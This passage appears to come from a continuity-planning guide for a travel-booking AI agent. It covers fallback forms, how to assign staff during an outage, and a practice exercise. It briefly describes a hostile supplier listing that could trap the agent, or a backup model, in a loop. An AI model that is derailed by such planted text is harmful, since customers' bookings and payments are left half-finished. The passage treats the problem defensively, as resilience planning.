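| The payment service | Search results and an offer to contact the customer later |

The fallback has to avoid whatever caused the failure. A second model would help during an outage at the first model's provider, but the same hostile listing might trap it in the same loop. An ordinary form would be safer in that case because it doesn't interpret the listing's text. The page should also show customers what isn't working, so they don't keep submitting the same request.

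Staff can replace only a small part of the agent's capacity. If each booking takes an employee ten minutes, handling two requests a second would take 1,200 employees working at once. A team of 20 could make 120 bookings an hour, less than 2% of the usual 7,200. But within minutes, the same team could contact the seven or eight customers who have a flight but no room. The company should therefore reserve its staff for half-finished bookings and urgent trips, and send other customers to the form.

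Those employees need access to the payment records and the suppliers' booking systems without going through the agent, and they need to practise. Synergetic Solutions' exercise asks participants to answer with the people, tools and plans they have that day, so they would quickly find out, for example, if the only person who can cancel a room by hand is on holiday.
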